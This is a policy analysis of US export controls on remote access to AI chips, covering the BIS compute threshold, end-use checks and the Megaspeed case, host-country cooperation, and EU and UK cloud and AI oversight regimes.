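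BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance (TPP) by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An AI chip can usually work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so its TPP is about the same either way. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips in a group.

The chip count includes chips across "linked data centers", which are connected by networks that let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. A provider therefore cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a Chinese developer's chips between Johor and Singapore if the two sites are linked in this way. It is unclear from the rule whether the provider must add up the chips used by separate Chinese customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

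The controls may apply even when the provider's direct customer is from an unrestricted country. Suppose a European company rents 1,000 chips in Johor and uses them to train a model for a Chinese company. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reads BIS's explanation as covering this case, and also those where the European company helps with the training or merely provides models to a Chinese company. A data centre may therefore have to ask its customers about their own customers.

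The rule makes an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products, services or content. A Chinese shopping company can rent any number of chips for its recommendations if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. WilmerHale notes that the data centre must provide computing power only for this purpose and that systems that generate new content do not qualify.

### A new use counts as a transfer

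A data centre may buy its chips when it has no Chinese customers and sign one up a year later. BIS treats this change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer within the country, which requires a licence, even if the chips stay in the same racks under the same operator. Morrison Foerster explains that the requirement applies to whoever has the chips at that point, even if they had no part in the original purchase.

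When suppliers sell chips that don't need a licence, they must tell the recipient that a later switch to restricted use will require one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A Singapore company that received this warning could not easily claim to be unaware of the American rule.

BIS normally exempts foreign-made products from its controls if they contain only a small share of American parts. It withdrew that exemption for chips that someone in the supply chain knows are going to a prohibited data-centre use. In that case, a server assembled in Thailand around Nvidia chips remains controlled even if all its other parts are Thai.

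Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027. A pending application is not enough. Data centres that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", according to BIS.

The wording leaves some doubt about who has to meet this deadline. BIS refers to data centres that provide a "significant volume" of compute without defining the phrase, although it probably means the 12 million threshold. WilmerHale also points out that BIS does not say which prohibition the licence would lift for an existing data centre. A cautious operator will probably apply anyway, since it could lose its next shipment of chips if it makes a mistake.

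### What happens if a data centre will not answer

A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, which under BIS's regulations includes being aware that the use is highly probable. A supplier therefore cannot protect itself by avoiding obvious questions. It must now find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control any of them.

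If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS calls this a "red flag". Unless the supplier resolves it before the sale, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the prohibited use. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists this among the main points for suppliers. Shipping anyway risks breaking US law, so the supplier has good reason to refuse the order.

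This is how American officials can use the law to get answers from a company they cannot directly compel. The Singapore company has no legal duty to answer BIS if it has no business in the United States, but it needs Nvidia or a distributor to keep selling it chips. In the earlier inequality, S is now the value of its future chip supply, and p, the chance of losing that supply, is high. Even a small AI cloud with no American customers would therefore have reason to cooperate.

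The supplier, however, receives the answer first and keeps it in its records. BIS can ask for those records, but the rule gives other governments no right to them. Other governments may still benefit indirectly, because once a provider has worked out who owns its customers and how many chips each can use, it could easily send them the same facts. Its promises of confidentiality and its fear of losing customers would still be obstacles to sharing.

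### The five listed countries

The rule also requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS considers chips more likely to reach prohibited users from these countries than from most others, and it can add countries to the list. US companies are exempt from this requirement, but not from the separate one for data centres that serve Chinese companies.

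| | Data-centre requirement | Five-country requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Anywhere in the world | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| What needs a licence | Supplying or using chips to give restricted companies more than 12 million aggregate TPP | Shipping listed chips to or within the country |
| US-headquartered recipients | Not exempt | Exempt, with monthly reports to BIS |
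| Exception for recommender systems | Yes | No |

Suppose the Singapore company wants 2,000 new Nvidia chips for its data centre in Johor, which serves only European customers. It needs a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia, although an American cloud company with the same plan would not need one. Either company would need a licence to rent 1,000 of the chips to a Chinese developer later.

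The exemption favours American cloud companies over local rivals in some of the fastest-growing markets for data centres. It might therefore increase the share of foreign compute that the United States can regulate through the companies operating it as well as through controls on the chips.

The monthly reports describe the products shipped in detail. WilmerHale and Morrison Foerster say the supplier must file them, while Katten says the recipient must. Either way, BIS should learn about most lawful new shipments to the five countries through these reports and licence applications. That would give it a count of chips, which Malaysia's government lacks.

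### What 12 million TPP can train

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip first sold in 2022, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s have a combined TPP of 12 million. TechCrunch estimated about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

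At the threshold, the chips could together perform 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second with 16-bit numbers (12 million trillion divided by 16). Real training runs are slower because chips are idle until data arrives or other chips finish their work. At 40% of peak speed, the chips would sustain 3 × 10^17 operations a second. The table shows how long they would take to train a model at that rate, or at double the rate if the developer could do all the work with 8-bit numbers.

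| Size of training run | With 16-bit numbers | With 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 1 year | About 6 months |
| 10^26 FLOP | About 10½ years | About 5 years |

Few developers would spend ten years on one model, so the threshold is far below what a new frontier model needs. The 30,000 chips in the earlier example of a frontier run would have about 40 times the threshold TPP. WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" because the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount as a small order without a licence.

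A low threshold makes sense if the aim is to limit Chinese companies' access to compute generally. BIS wants to control running models as well as training them, and a few hundred chips can serve a finished model to many users or refine an existing one. The threshold also covers the deals that prompted concern. Even if each chip had only an H100's TPP, INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Indonesia would total about three times the threshold, and Tencent's 15,000 in Japan about 20 times.

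The threshold measures computing capacity, not total computation, so it is a poor guide to the size of a training run. A Chinese developer that rented 800 H100s for a day would exceed it, although at 40% of peak speed the chips would perform only about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. A developer that rented 700 for two years would stay below it and could complete a run of about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

A developer could also rent 700 chips from each of several providers. If it connected the chips to train one model, the providers' data centres might count as linked, but each provider would need to know about the others. If it used the chips for separate jobs, it could have several times the threshold in total without any provider needing a licence. BIS can tell an individual company that it needs a licence for particular chips or destinations, but it first has to suspect a problem.

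### Who uses the chips, and what they train

The rule restricts who uses advanced chips but does not oversee frontier training as such. An American, British or Indian developer could rent 100,000 chips in Johor and train the most capable model in the world, and the rule would not require it to tell BIS. If the provider were American, monthly reports would include the shipment of the chips but not the training run. If the provider were from Singapore, it would need a licence because of the chips' destination, whatever its customers trained on them.

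Even for Chinese customers, the rule does not require anyone to test a model, protect its weights or report how many FLOP were used to train it. BIS considers licence applications case by case, so it could perhaps approve a rental on condition that the provider supplied such information. But officials who want to keep compute from China would probably rather refuse a large training run than supervise it.

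The abandoned cloud proposal of January 2024 came closer to overseeing training because it would have required American providers to report certain foreign customers' training runs to the government. Under the November rule, a provider learns more about who its customers are but does not have to tell anyone what they are training. A government concerned about the dangers of a particular model, whoever develops it, would still need the provider's help or another law.

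### Did Congress give BIS this power?

BIS relies on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it control the export, re-export and transfer of items. A chip is an item, but renting out its computing power is a service. WilmerHale therefore doubts that the Act clearly supports every part of the rule, especially where BIS seems to require a licence for the service itself.

BIS describes the rule as "a logical extension of existing controls". It can argue that it is regulating the chips and only taking account of how the buyer will use them, as it has long done with goods that might help someone build missiles or nuclear weapons. Its regulations also already counted a change in an item's use as a transfer. This argument is fairly strong when a supplier ships new chips to a data centre knowing that the data centre will rent them to a Chinese company.

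The case is weaker for chips that are already installed. The operator was renting them out both before and after the Chinese customer arrived, so it could argue that neither the user nor the use has changed. BIS would have to answer that the remote customer's identity is part of the use. That is hard to reconcile with its 2009 and 2014 opinions, which treated the customer as receiving no item.

BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act also counts against the view that it already has power over chip rentals, since an agency does not usually ask Congress for a power it thinks it has. BIS may only have wanted to remove doubt, though. If Congress passed the Act after all, that would largely settle the argument about future rentals.

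Whether past rentals needed a licence is a separate dispute. BIS now maintains that some have needed one since 2023, because its October 2023 rule covered chips exported "for" a company headquartered in China. According to WilmerHale, BIS applies this to cases where the Chinese company bought the chips or remotely used more than half of the data centre's compute. BIS says companies in violation should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable", and National Law Review objects that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing delivered as a service.

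The strongest evidence against BIS's position comes from its own *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). That document introduced the wording on which the agency now relies, but in it BIS also wrote that it was still considering a response to rented computing. BIS would have had little left to consider if the new wording had already dealt with the problem.

Courts may never settle these questions. The 2018 Act exempts BIS from the main law that companies use to challenge federal regulations, which leaves them with narrower and more difficult arguments. Companies that need licences from BIS may also not want to sue it. The rule could therefore change what data centres do even if parts of it have a weak legal basis.

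### Chips and countries beyond American reach

Huawei's Ascend chips are the obvious alternative for a data centre that wants to avoid US conditions, but BIS claims authority over many of these too. In guidance issued in May 2025, it said that advanced chips designed by Chinese companies were probably subject to US rules and might have been made in violation of them. Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025) explains that anyone who used such chips, even outside the United States, therefore risked penalties.

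A provider in Johor with American investors might take that warning seriously, but an operator in Shanghai that already uses Huawei chips has little reason to. The United States can threaten a data centre's chip supply only as long as the operator wants American chips. If Chinese chips became good and plentiful enough, a provider could use them in a data centre for its Chinese customers. For now, Chinese companies still seem to value American hardware, since they are willing to sign contracts for thousands of Nvidia chips abroad.

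China can also make it risky for companies to obey the American rule. Under its 2021 rules, China's commerce ministry can forbid Chinese companies to comply with foreign laws it considers unjustified. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of the same year lets Chinese companies sue organisations that carry out discriminatory foreign measures against them. A Singapore provider that cancelled a Chinese developer's contract because of the American rule might face such a lawsuit, and would have much more to lose if it had assets in China.

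China also has leverage through its supply of rare earths, metals that chip-making equipment and many other products depend on. In October 2025 it announced that some foreign-made goods would need a Chinese licence if they contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It suspended the measure for a year the following month, after talks with Washington. Much like the American controls, the measure attached a condition to a material that would still apply when the material was used in products made elsewhere. A provider or chip supplier could one day need permission from both governments.

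### Finding out what happens inside the building

BIS can deny a data centre more chips, blacklist it or prosecute anyone involved who comes under US jurisdiction. But a provider may give its supplier false answers, and a Chinese company may use a customer from another country to hide its involvement.

BIS has also been reluctant to shut down chips that are already running. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, the bureau's May 2026 guidance did not, "until further notice", require data centres to stop using chips that had reached them without the necessary licence. A sudden shutdown could harm customers who had done nothing wrong. But a provider that already has enough chips for a few years may worry less about losing future shipments.

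The November rule therefore also threatens host governments. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them, require more licences for chips or downgrade their status in its export system. This gives countries such as Malaysia a reason to help, but it does not show BIS what is happening in a particular data centre. To find out whether a Chinese customer is using 700 chips or 7,000, someone has to examine the provider's machines and accounts, and American officials can do that only if the host government and the provider let them in.

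## What cooperation have host governments and operators given US officials?

American officials need the host government's permission to inspect chips in a foreign data centre, and they usually get it. China delayed such inspections for years, then allowed more after the United States threatened to cut off supplies to companies it could not check. Singapore helped American agents inspect Megaspeed in 2025, and Malaysia has told its data centres to follow US rules. Several Gulf buyers have gone further and accepted American conditions before receiving any chips.

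### How an end-use check works

An end-use check is a visit by officials of an exporting state to confirm that a controlled item is where the buyer said it would be and that the buyer is using it as declared. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes two kinds: a pre-licence check, made before shipment to establish that the buyer is genuine, and a post-shipment verification. BIS specialists choose which shipments to check from shipping records, licences and intelligence reports. An export control officer then visits the buyer, and the specialists rate the result as favourable, unfavourable or unverified. A check is unverified if the officer could not finish it, for example because nobody could find the buyer or the buyer refused entry.

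The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*, and all but 54 took place after shipment. Officers stationed at US embassies and consulates did about 88% of them. According to the findings of a House bill, reproduced by Congress.wiki, only 11 of these officers were abroad in 2025, which would mean almost 150 checks each.

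The officers are enforcing American law on foreign soil, so they need the host state's consent as well as the buyer's. A government that dislikes a visit can leave the request unanswered or keep failing to find a date instead of forbidding it.

An officer can count servers and compare their serial numbers with the seller's records, but cannot see who is using them remotely. Before the November 2026 rule, a data centre that had all its chips in place might therefore have earned a favourable rating even if all its customers were Chinese. To check compliance with that rule, officers will need to see contracts and usage records as well as hardware.

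### China and the threat of listing

In April 2004 the American and Chinese governments exchanged letters on end-use visits. China's commerce ministry arranges the visits and its officials accompany the Americans, so the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cannot arrive unannounced. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, told Export Compliance Daily (2022) that the ministry had routinely "constrained" the visits and sometimes gave BIS only half a day to complete one.

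Since 7 October 2022, BIS's policy has been to begin adding a company to its Unverified List if the host government has prevented a check on the company for 60 days after BIS asked for it. After another 60 days, BIS can begin moving the company to the Entity List, as Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 31 Chinese Entities to Its Unverified List* (2022) explains. A company on the Unverified List can still buy American goods, but its suppliers cannot use licence exceptions and must get a signed statement from it before sending goods that need no licence. Suppliers to a company on the Entity List need a licence, which BIS often refuses.

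The policy can punish a company for something its government did. In *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security accepted that a company might pose a risk because of circumstances "outside of its own control". The policy is hard on a company that would have welcomed the inspectors, but it gives that company a strong reason to complain to its own government. The threatened trading ban that preceded China's agreement to audit inspections worked similarly.

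BIS added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List on the same day, including the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies and several universities. It removed nine others it had managed to check. For organisations already on the list, the second 60-day period began at once, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. BIS later removed another 27 after verifying them, according to the law firm Wiley's *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*. The removals showed companies and governments that cooperation could get a name off the list.

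The number of checks in China and Hong Kong then rose sharply. The US fiscal year starts in October, so the 2023 figures cover almost exactly the first year of the new policy.

| Fiscal year | Post-shipment verifications | Exports for each verification |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 | About 18,600 |
| 2021 | 84 | About 24,600 |
| 2022 | 62 | About 32,600 |
| 2023 | 238 | About 8,000 |
| 2024 | 174 | About 10,300 |

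The timing suggests that the threat worked, but in December 2022 China also lifted the pandemic restrictions that had made visits difficult. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General does not explain the increase. The numbers in 2024 were twice their 2020 level, which may mean that the end of the restrictions was not the only cause, but 2020 is a poor baseline because it was partly a pandemic year. The policy probably caused some of the increase, though nobody can say how much.

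BIS did not make full use of the access it had. The inspector general found that 23 of the 642 verifications in the table never took place. Another 76 stayed open past BIS's own deadlines, half of them for more than a year. Because these cases were still open, staff failed to add the companies involved in 13 of them to an internal watch list. BIS managers learned of the backlog only from the audit. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) had already reported in May 2026 that BIS lacked detailed written procedures for end-use checks. A regulator of AI compute could obtain a host government's consent and still learn little if it had too few people to make the visits and follow up on them.

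### The inspection of Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore neocloud whose subsidiary ran Nvidia chips in Johor, was once an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company. By November 2025 its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to Bloomberg figures cited in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. The US Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 over possible breaches of export controls.

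In February 2025 Singapore's police and customs service opened their own investigation into several companies, including Megaspeed, over suspected false declarations connected with server purchases. Such declarations would break Singapore's laws even if no one had broken American ones.

In May 2025, American investigators then asked Megaspeed's supplier, Nvidia, for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an on-site check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the same month. The US Justice Department later took charge of a criminal investigation.

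The Commerce and Justice departments described these events in a joint statement on 16 November 2026, but neither they nor Singapore appears to have published what the June check found. It is unclear whether the officers could account for all of Megaspeed's chips, or whether Nvidia stopped selling because of the visit. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the departments announced no charges against the company. Singapore's officers have no authority in Malaysia, so their help could not have given US officials access to the data centres in Johor.

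Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that it cooperated with the American inspections. It has described its business as "legitimate and lawful", according to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*. It has also hired a US law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips and check its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Publishing a full count could settle much of the dispute, although some would doubt a count that the company had paid for.

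Singapore's home affairs ministry said on 12 November 2026 that there was not enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations, and cited the limited information it had received from the United States and other countries. Police gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning because they believed she had played down her role at Megaspeed. They are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

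The ministry also complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help despite repeated requests. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* reports that the complaint particularly concerned Super Micro, an American server supplier that is part of the Singapore inquiry. If Singapore's account is right, it gave American agents access to Megaspeed and got little help in return, though the Justice Department may have had good reasons to hold back, such as protecting its own criminal case.

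On 23 November 2026 (24 November in Singapore), BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. One of the six was Apex Enterprise Solutions, the Alibaba-owned firm that had a financing arrangement with Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix. BIS will normally refuse licences to supply any of the seven. Alibaba called the listing of Apex a mistake and said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens*. Listing is an administrative measure and does not prove that a company committed a crime.

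The listing came 17 months after the on-site check. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying despite repeated warnings. President Trump defended the commerce secretary, saying he might have delayed because of the risk of "a blowup with China". A government may hesitate to use even a very strong threat if a third country would react badly.

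The listing may have little direct effect on Megaspeed's supply, because Nvidia had already stopped selling to it. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, also pointed out that BIS had left out a provision it often uses to cover more foreign-made goods. But a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. The listing probably had more effect on landlords and lenders, such as DayOne, because it gave them a public reason to avoid the company.

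### Singapore offers to facilitate checks

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, responded to the US rule on remote access the day after BIS announced it. He said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but would act against businesses that used Singapore to get around them or that broke its own laws. His government could facilitate checks if US officials had concerns about chips in Singapore, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*.

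In February 2025 a minister told Singapore's Parliament that customs officers helped foreign investigators "to the extent our law permits". Later that month, according to Mondaq's *The United States And Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement* (2025), prosecutors charged three people who had allegedly named Malaysia as the final destination of servers that may have gone elsewhere. Singapore could prosecute a false customs declaration under its own law without deciding whether anyone had broken an American rule.

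Wong's offer covers only a small share of the chips sold through Singapore. Nvidia attributed 22% of its global chip revenue to Singapore, but only about 1% of the chips are used there, because most chips whose sales are booked in Singapore are shipped straight to other countries. Wong said his government tracks the chips in Singapore's own data centres and knows "exactly how they are deployed". It presumably knows much less about chips that a Singapore company keeps in Johor.

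Singapore also wants access to American technology in return. On 17 November its digital minister, Josephine Teo, met the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access". They praised the two governments' record of cooperation, although Singapore had publicly complained about the Justice Department and the FBI. BIS, which Singapore had helped in June 2025, is part of a different department.

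### Malaysia tells operators to comply

In July 2025, Malaysia introduced permits that effectively made the country an extension of US export controls, according to The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*. However, the permits did not apply to rentals.

After the November rule, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centres unwilling to follow US regulations "should not operate in Malaysia". The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026) reports that his ministry also had the investment agency warn operators against dealing with the seven blacklisted companies. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" in an interview reported in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

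Malaysia has a lot to lose from the curbs. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. CIMB Bank estimated that in a worst case, with six months of disruption and a quarter of construction postponed, the curbs could take 0.19 percentage points off economic growth in 2027.

Johari was more cautious about accusing anyone, saying that Malaysia had received no evidence that data centre tenants had re-exported chips in breach of US rules and would need shipping documents before it could act. He was also still asking Washington whether the licensing requirements covered services that data centres provide to third parties, so Malaysia had promised that its operators would comply before it knew exactly what they had to do.

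The other Southeast Asian countries named in the rule have weaker export control laws. Thailand has not fully implemented its framework for controlling strategic exports, and Indonesia has no dedicated one, according to an expert quoted by CNA. Their governments could still invite American inspectors, but would find it harder to punish a company that moved its chips elsewhere.

### G42 and the Gulf governments

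Buyers in the Gulf have given the United States assurances in advance. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that had close ties to Chinese suppliers, said in 2023 that it was phasing out Chinese hardware to keep its American partners. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42. The two companies also signed a binding agreement that gave the American and Emirati governments assurances about security and the responsible use of AI.

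The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia later made their own agreements with the United States. BIS says these technology partnerships, concluded in 2025, let the two countries invest in advanced American chips "under strong security conditions". In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements.

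These conditions could in principle cover much of what a compute regulator would want, including regular reports and limits on who may use the chips. The governments have published few of the detailed terms, so how well they work is hard to judge. G42 accepted the deal voluntarily, but its duties under the contract and the export licence were binding from then on.

### Would they cooperate without the threat?

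End-use checks fall between voluntary and compulsory. American courts won't fine a Chinese company because the Chinese government blocked a visit, but BIS can make it illegal for suppliers to sell to that company without a licence, which could hurt a data centre that depends on Nvidia chips more than a fine would.

In the earlier inequality, the hypothetical small AI cloud declined to cooperate because it had only $0.25 million to set against costs of $9 million. If refusing instead carried a 5% chance of losing a supply of chips that would earn it $200 million, the expected sanction would rise to $10 million and the company would cooperate, even though its opinion of the regulator and the cost of disclosure had not changed.

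Governments had other motives too. Singapore had begun its own investigation before the June 2025 check, and it wants a reputation as a clean place to do business. The law professor Liu Han-Wei told CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* that the November rule places duties on companies and that each government's response "remains its own decision". Malaysia seems to have the least choice of the three Asian governments, because it has the most data centres at risk and accepted the American rules before it fully understood them. China clearly could refuse, since it had obstructed checks for years, and Singapore was probably somewhere in between.

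The Megaspeed case also allows a rare comparison because each government wanted the other's help with the same company. The United States could threaten the supply of chips, and it got a joint inspection within months of Singapore opening its own inquiry. Singapore had an experienced police force, good relations with Washington and a recent favour to point to, but it could make no comparable threat. It says it got little help from the Justice Department and the FBI. One case cannot prove that leverage made the difference, particularly when only one side has described the requests, but a government with fewer advantages than Singapore has little reason to expect more help.

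Such a government would have the best chance if it asked for information that the host had already collected for its own purposes. Singapore could describe how companies use the chips in its data centres without sending out inspectors, if its confidentiality rules allowed it. For chips in Johor, the government would have to ask Malaysia, which had no rule requiring data centres to identify their customers.

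## Can a regulator reach a foreign provider through its own market?

A regulator can put pressure on a foreign provider through its own market if the provider earns enough there to accept conditions for staying. Any government can decide what companies may sell to its citizens and what its banks, hospitals and power companies may buy, whereas few can threaten a data centre's chip supply as the United States does. The European Union already supervises the largest cloud companies in this way, because its banks depend on them. It also regulates foreign AI developers that sell models in Europe, and the British government has asked Parliament for a power that might also apply to foreign developers.

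### Conditions for sellers and conditions for buyers

A government can set conditions on sales in its own market. A carmaker that wants to sell in the EU has to meet EU safety standards, wherever its factory is. If it ignores them, the authorities can stop those sales without sending anyone abroad.

A government can also regulate a foreign provider's customers. Banks need a licence to operate, so their regulator can forbid them to use a cloud company that doesn't meet certain conditions. If the cloud company refuses the conditions, it loses the banks as customers. The regulator only has to give orders to the banks, which it already supervises.

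Either way, the regulator can threaten a provider with no more than what it would lose by leaving the market. That would work on the large cloud company in the earlier inequality, but not on the small AI cloud, which had no sales in the regulator's country.

Companies sometimes apply one market's rules everywhere because running two systems would cost more. The law professor Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect" when the rules come from the EU. She argues that it depends partly on whether a company can cheaply treat one market differently. A cloud company would find it hard to write secure firmware for Europe alone, but it could easily keep detailed records on its European customers and none on those in Johor. Conditions on market access are therefore more likely to improve a provider's security everywhere than to produce information about training runs elsewhere.

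### How the EU chose 19 technology companies to supervise

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is the closest existing thing to public supervision of cloud companies. Since January 2025, it has required banks, insurers, stock exchanges and most other financial companies in the EU to manage the risk that their computer systems fail, including systems they rent from others. It also lets EU authorities directly oversee technology companies that the financial sector could not easily do without.

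Three EU authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, decide together which companies are critical. They start from registers in which every financial company lists its technology contracts. They then consider four things:

- how badly a large failure at the provider would disrupt financial services
- how important the financial companies that rely on it are
- whether those companies use it for critical functions
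- how hard it would be to replace

A provider that the authorities have left out can also ask them to designate it.

The authorities published their first list on 18 November 2025. It named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, the data centre landlords Equinix and Digital Realty, and telecoms, consulting and financial data companies. It did not include Alibaba, Tencent or any neocloud. The criteria measure how much European finance depends on a provider, so a company could host the world's largest training run without qualifying.

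### What the overseers can demand

One of the three authorities becomes the lead overseer for each provider, much as the National Bank of Belgium is for Swift, but with legal powers from the start. The lead overseer can demand documents, open investigations, inspect premises and make recommendations on matters such as security, backups and subcontractors.

If a provider withholds information or obstructs an investigation, the lead overseer can charge it a penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for at most six months. A provider with turnover of $100 billion a year would pay up to about $2.7 million a day, or $500 million over six months. That is 0.5% of its annual turnover, so a provider with something serious to hide could afford to pay the penalty rather than comply.

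The recommendations are not binding. A provider has 60 days to accept them or explain why it won't, and the lead overseer can make a refusal public. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to suspend their use of the service or end their contracts. This would also hurt the banks, which would have to move their systems quickly, so regulators would probably hesitate to do it to one of the largest cloud companies.

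DORA also lets financial companies use a critical provider from outside the EU only if the provider sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation, which gives regulators a company within their jurisdiction. For the providers designated in November 2025, that period ended in November 2026. The largest American cloud companies already had European subsidiaries. The rule does not require providers to keep data or machines in Europe, so a European subsidiary may answer for services that run in Virginia or Singapore.

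### Article 36 and inspections outside the EU

Article 36 of DORA deals with inspections in other countries. The lead overseer can consider one only if it can't do its work through the subsidiary or at the provider's premises in the EU. It must then meet four conditions:

1. The lead overseer considers the inspection necessary for its duties.
2. The inspection directly concerns services to financial companies in the EU.
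3. The provider consents.
4. The lead overseer has notified the local authority, which has not objected.

Either the provider or the host state can prevent a visit. A provider that withholds its consent has apparently broken no duty, so the refusal itself should not bring a penalty. The lead overseer would have to base its conclusions on the documents it had, and could take the lack of a visit into account in its recommendations. A provider that relies on European banks would still have reason to consent, because those recommendations could eventually lead customers to leave.

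The EU made inspections abroad depend on consent, even though it is one of the world's largest markets and the companies it was regulating did billions of euros of business there. A compute regulator with a smaller market could hardly expect better terms, but it could copy the arrangement and obtain documents through the provider's local subsidiary.

The condition about financial services would also exclude most AI training. Suppose one of the 19 companies has a data centre in Johor where some machines hold backups for a German bank and others train a model for an AI developer. If the company consented and Malaysia did not object, EU inspectors could examine how the company protects the bank's backups, but they would have no reason under DORA to ask how many chips the developer was using or what it was using them for.

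### Britain's rules for critical suppliers to finance

Britain has a similar regime, in which the Treasury designates "critical third parties" whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority oversee them. The regulators' rules took effect in January 2025.

| | EU (DORA) | UK (critical third parties) |
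|---|---|---|
| Who designates | Three EU financial authorities | The Treasury |
| Local presence | An EU subsidiary within 12 months | Someone authorised to receive official documents, but no subsidiary |
| Financial penalty | Up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover for each day | None |
| Strongest sanction | Regulators order financial companies to suspend or end contracts | Regulators restrict or forbid the provider's services to financial companies |
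| Companies designated | 19 in November 2025 | None by January 2026 |

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Treasury for not having designated any company in the year since the rules took effect, and called on it to designate the main cloud and AI providers by the end of 2026. Amazon Web Services was an obvious candidate, because an outage there had disrupted several British banks the previous October. Also in January, the British regulators signed a memorandum of understanding with the three EU authorities on overseeing the same providers. But until the Treasury designates a company, the regulators can learn about it only from the banks that use it or by asking the company itself.

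The EU may extend conditions on buyers beyond finance. Its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would sort cloud services into four assurance levels. On 12 November 2026, the two members of the European Parliament responsible for the bill proposed that private companies in critical sectors should also assess which level they need, according to the trade association techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*. The requirement would apply only to a company's critical activities, so an electricity company might need a high-assurance service to control the grid but could choose any provider for its office email. Like DORA, the proposal covers what European companies buy, and a regulator would learn little from it about a provider's other customers.

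### What the EU AI Act can ask of developers

The EU AI Act applies to a developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based and wherever it trained the model. These developers' duties under the Act began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. A developer outside the EU must normally appoint a representative in the EU.

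The developer must document how it built the model, including how much compute it used and how long training took. If training used more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. Developers reserve chips for such large training runs well in advance, so the Commission might hear about a run before it finishes.

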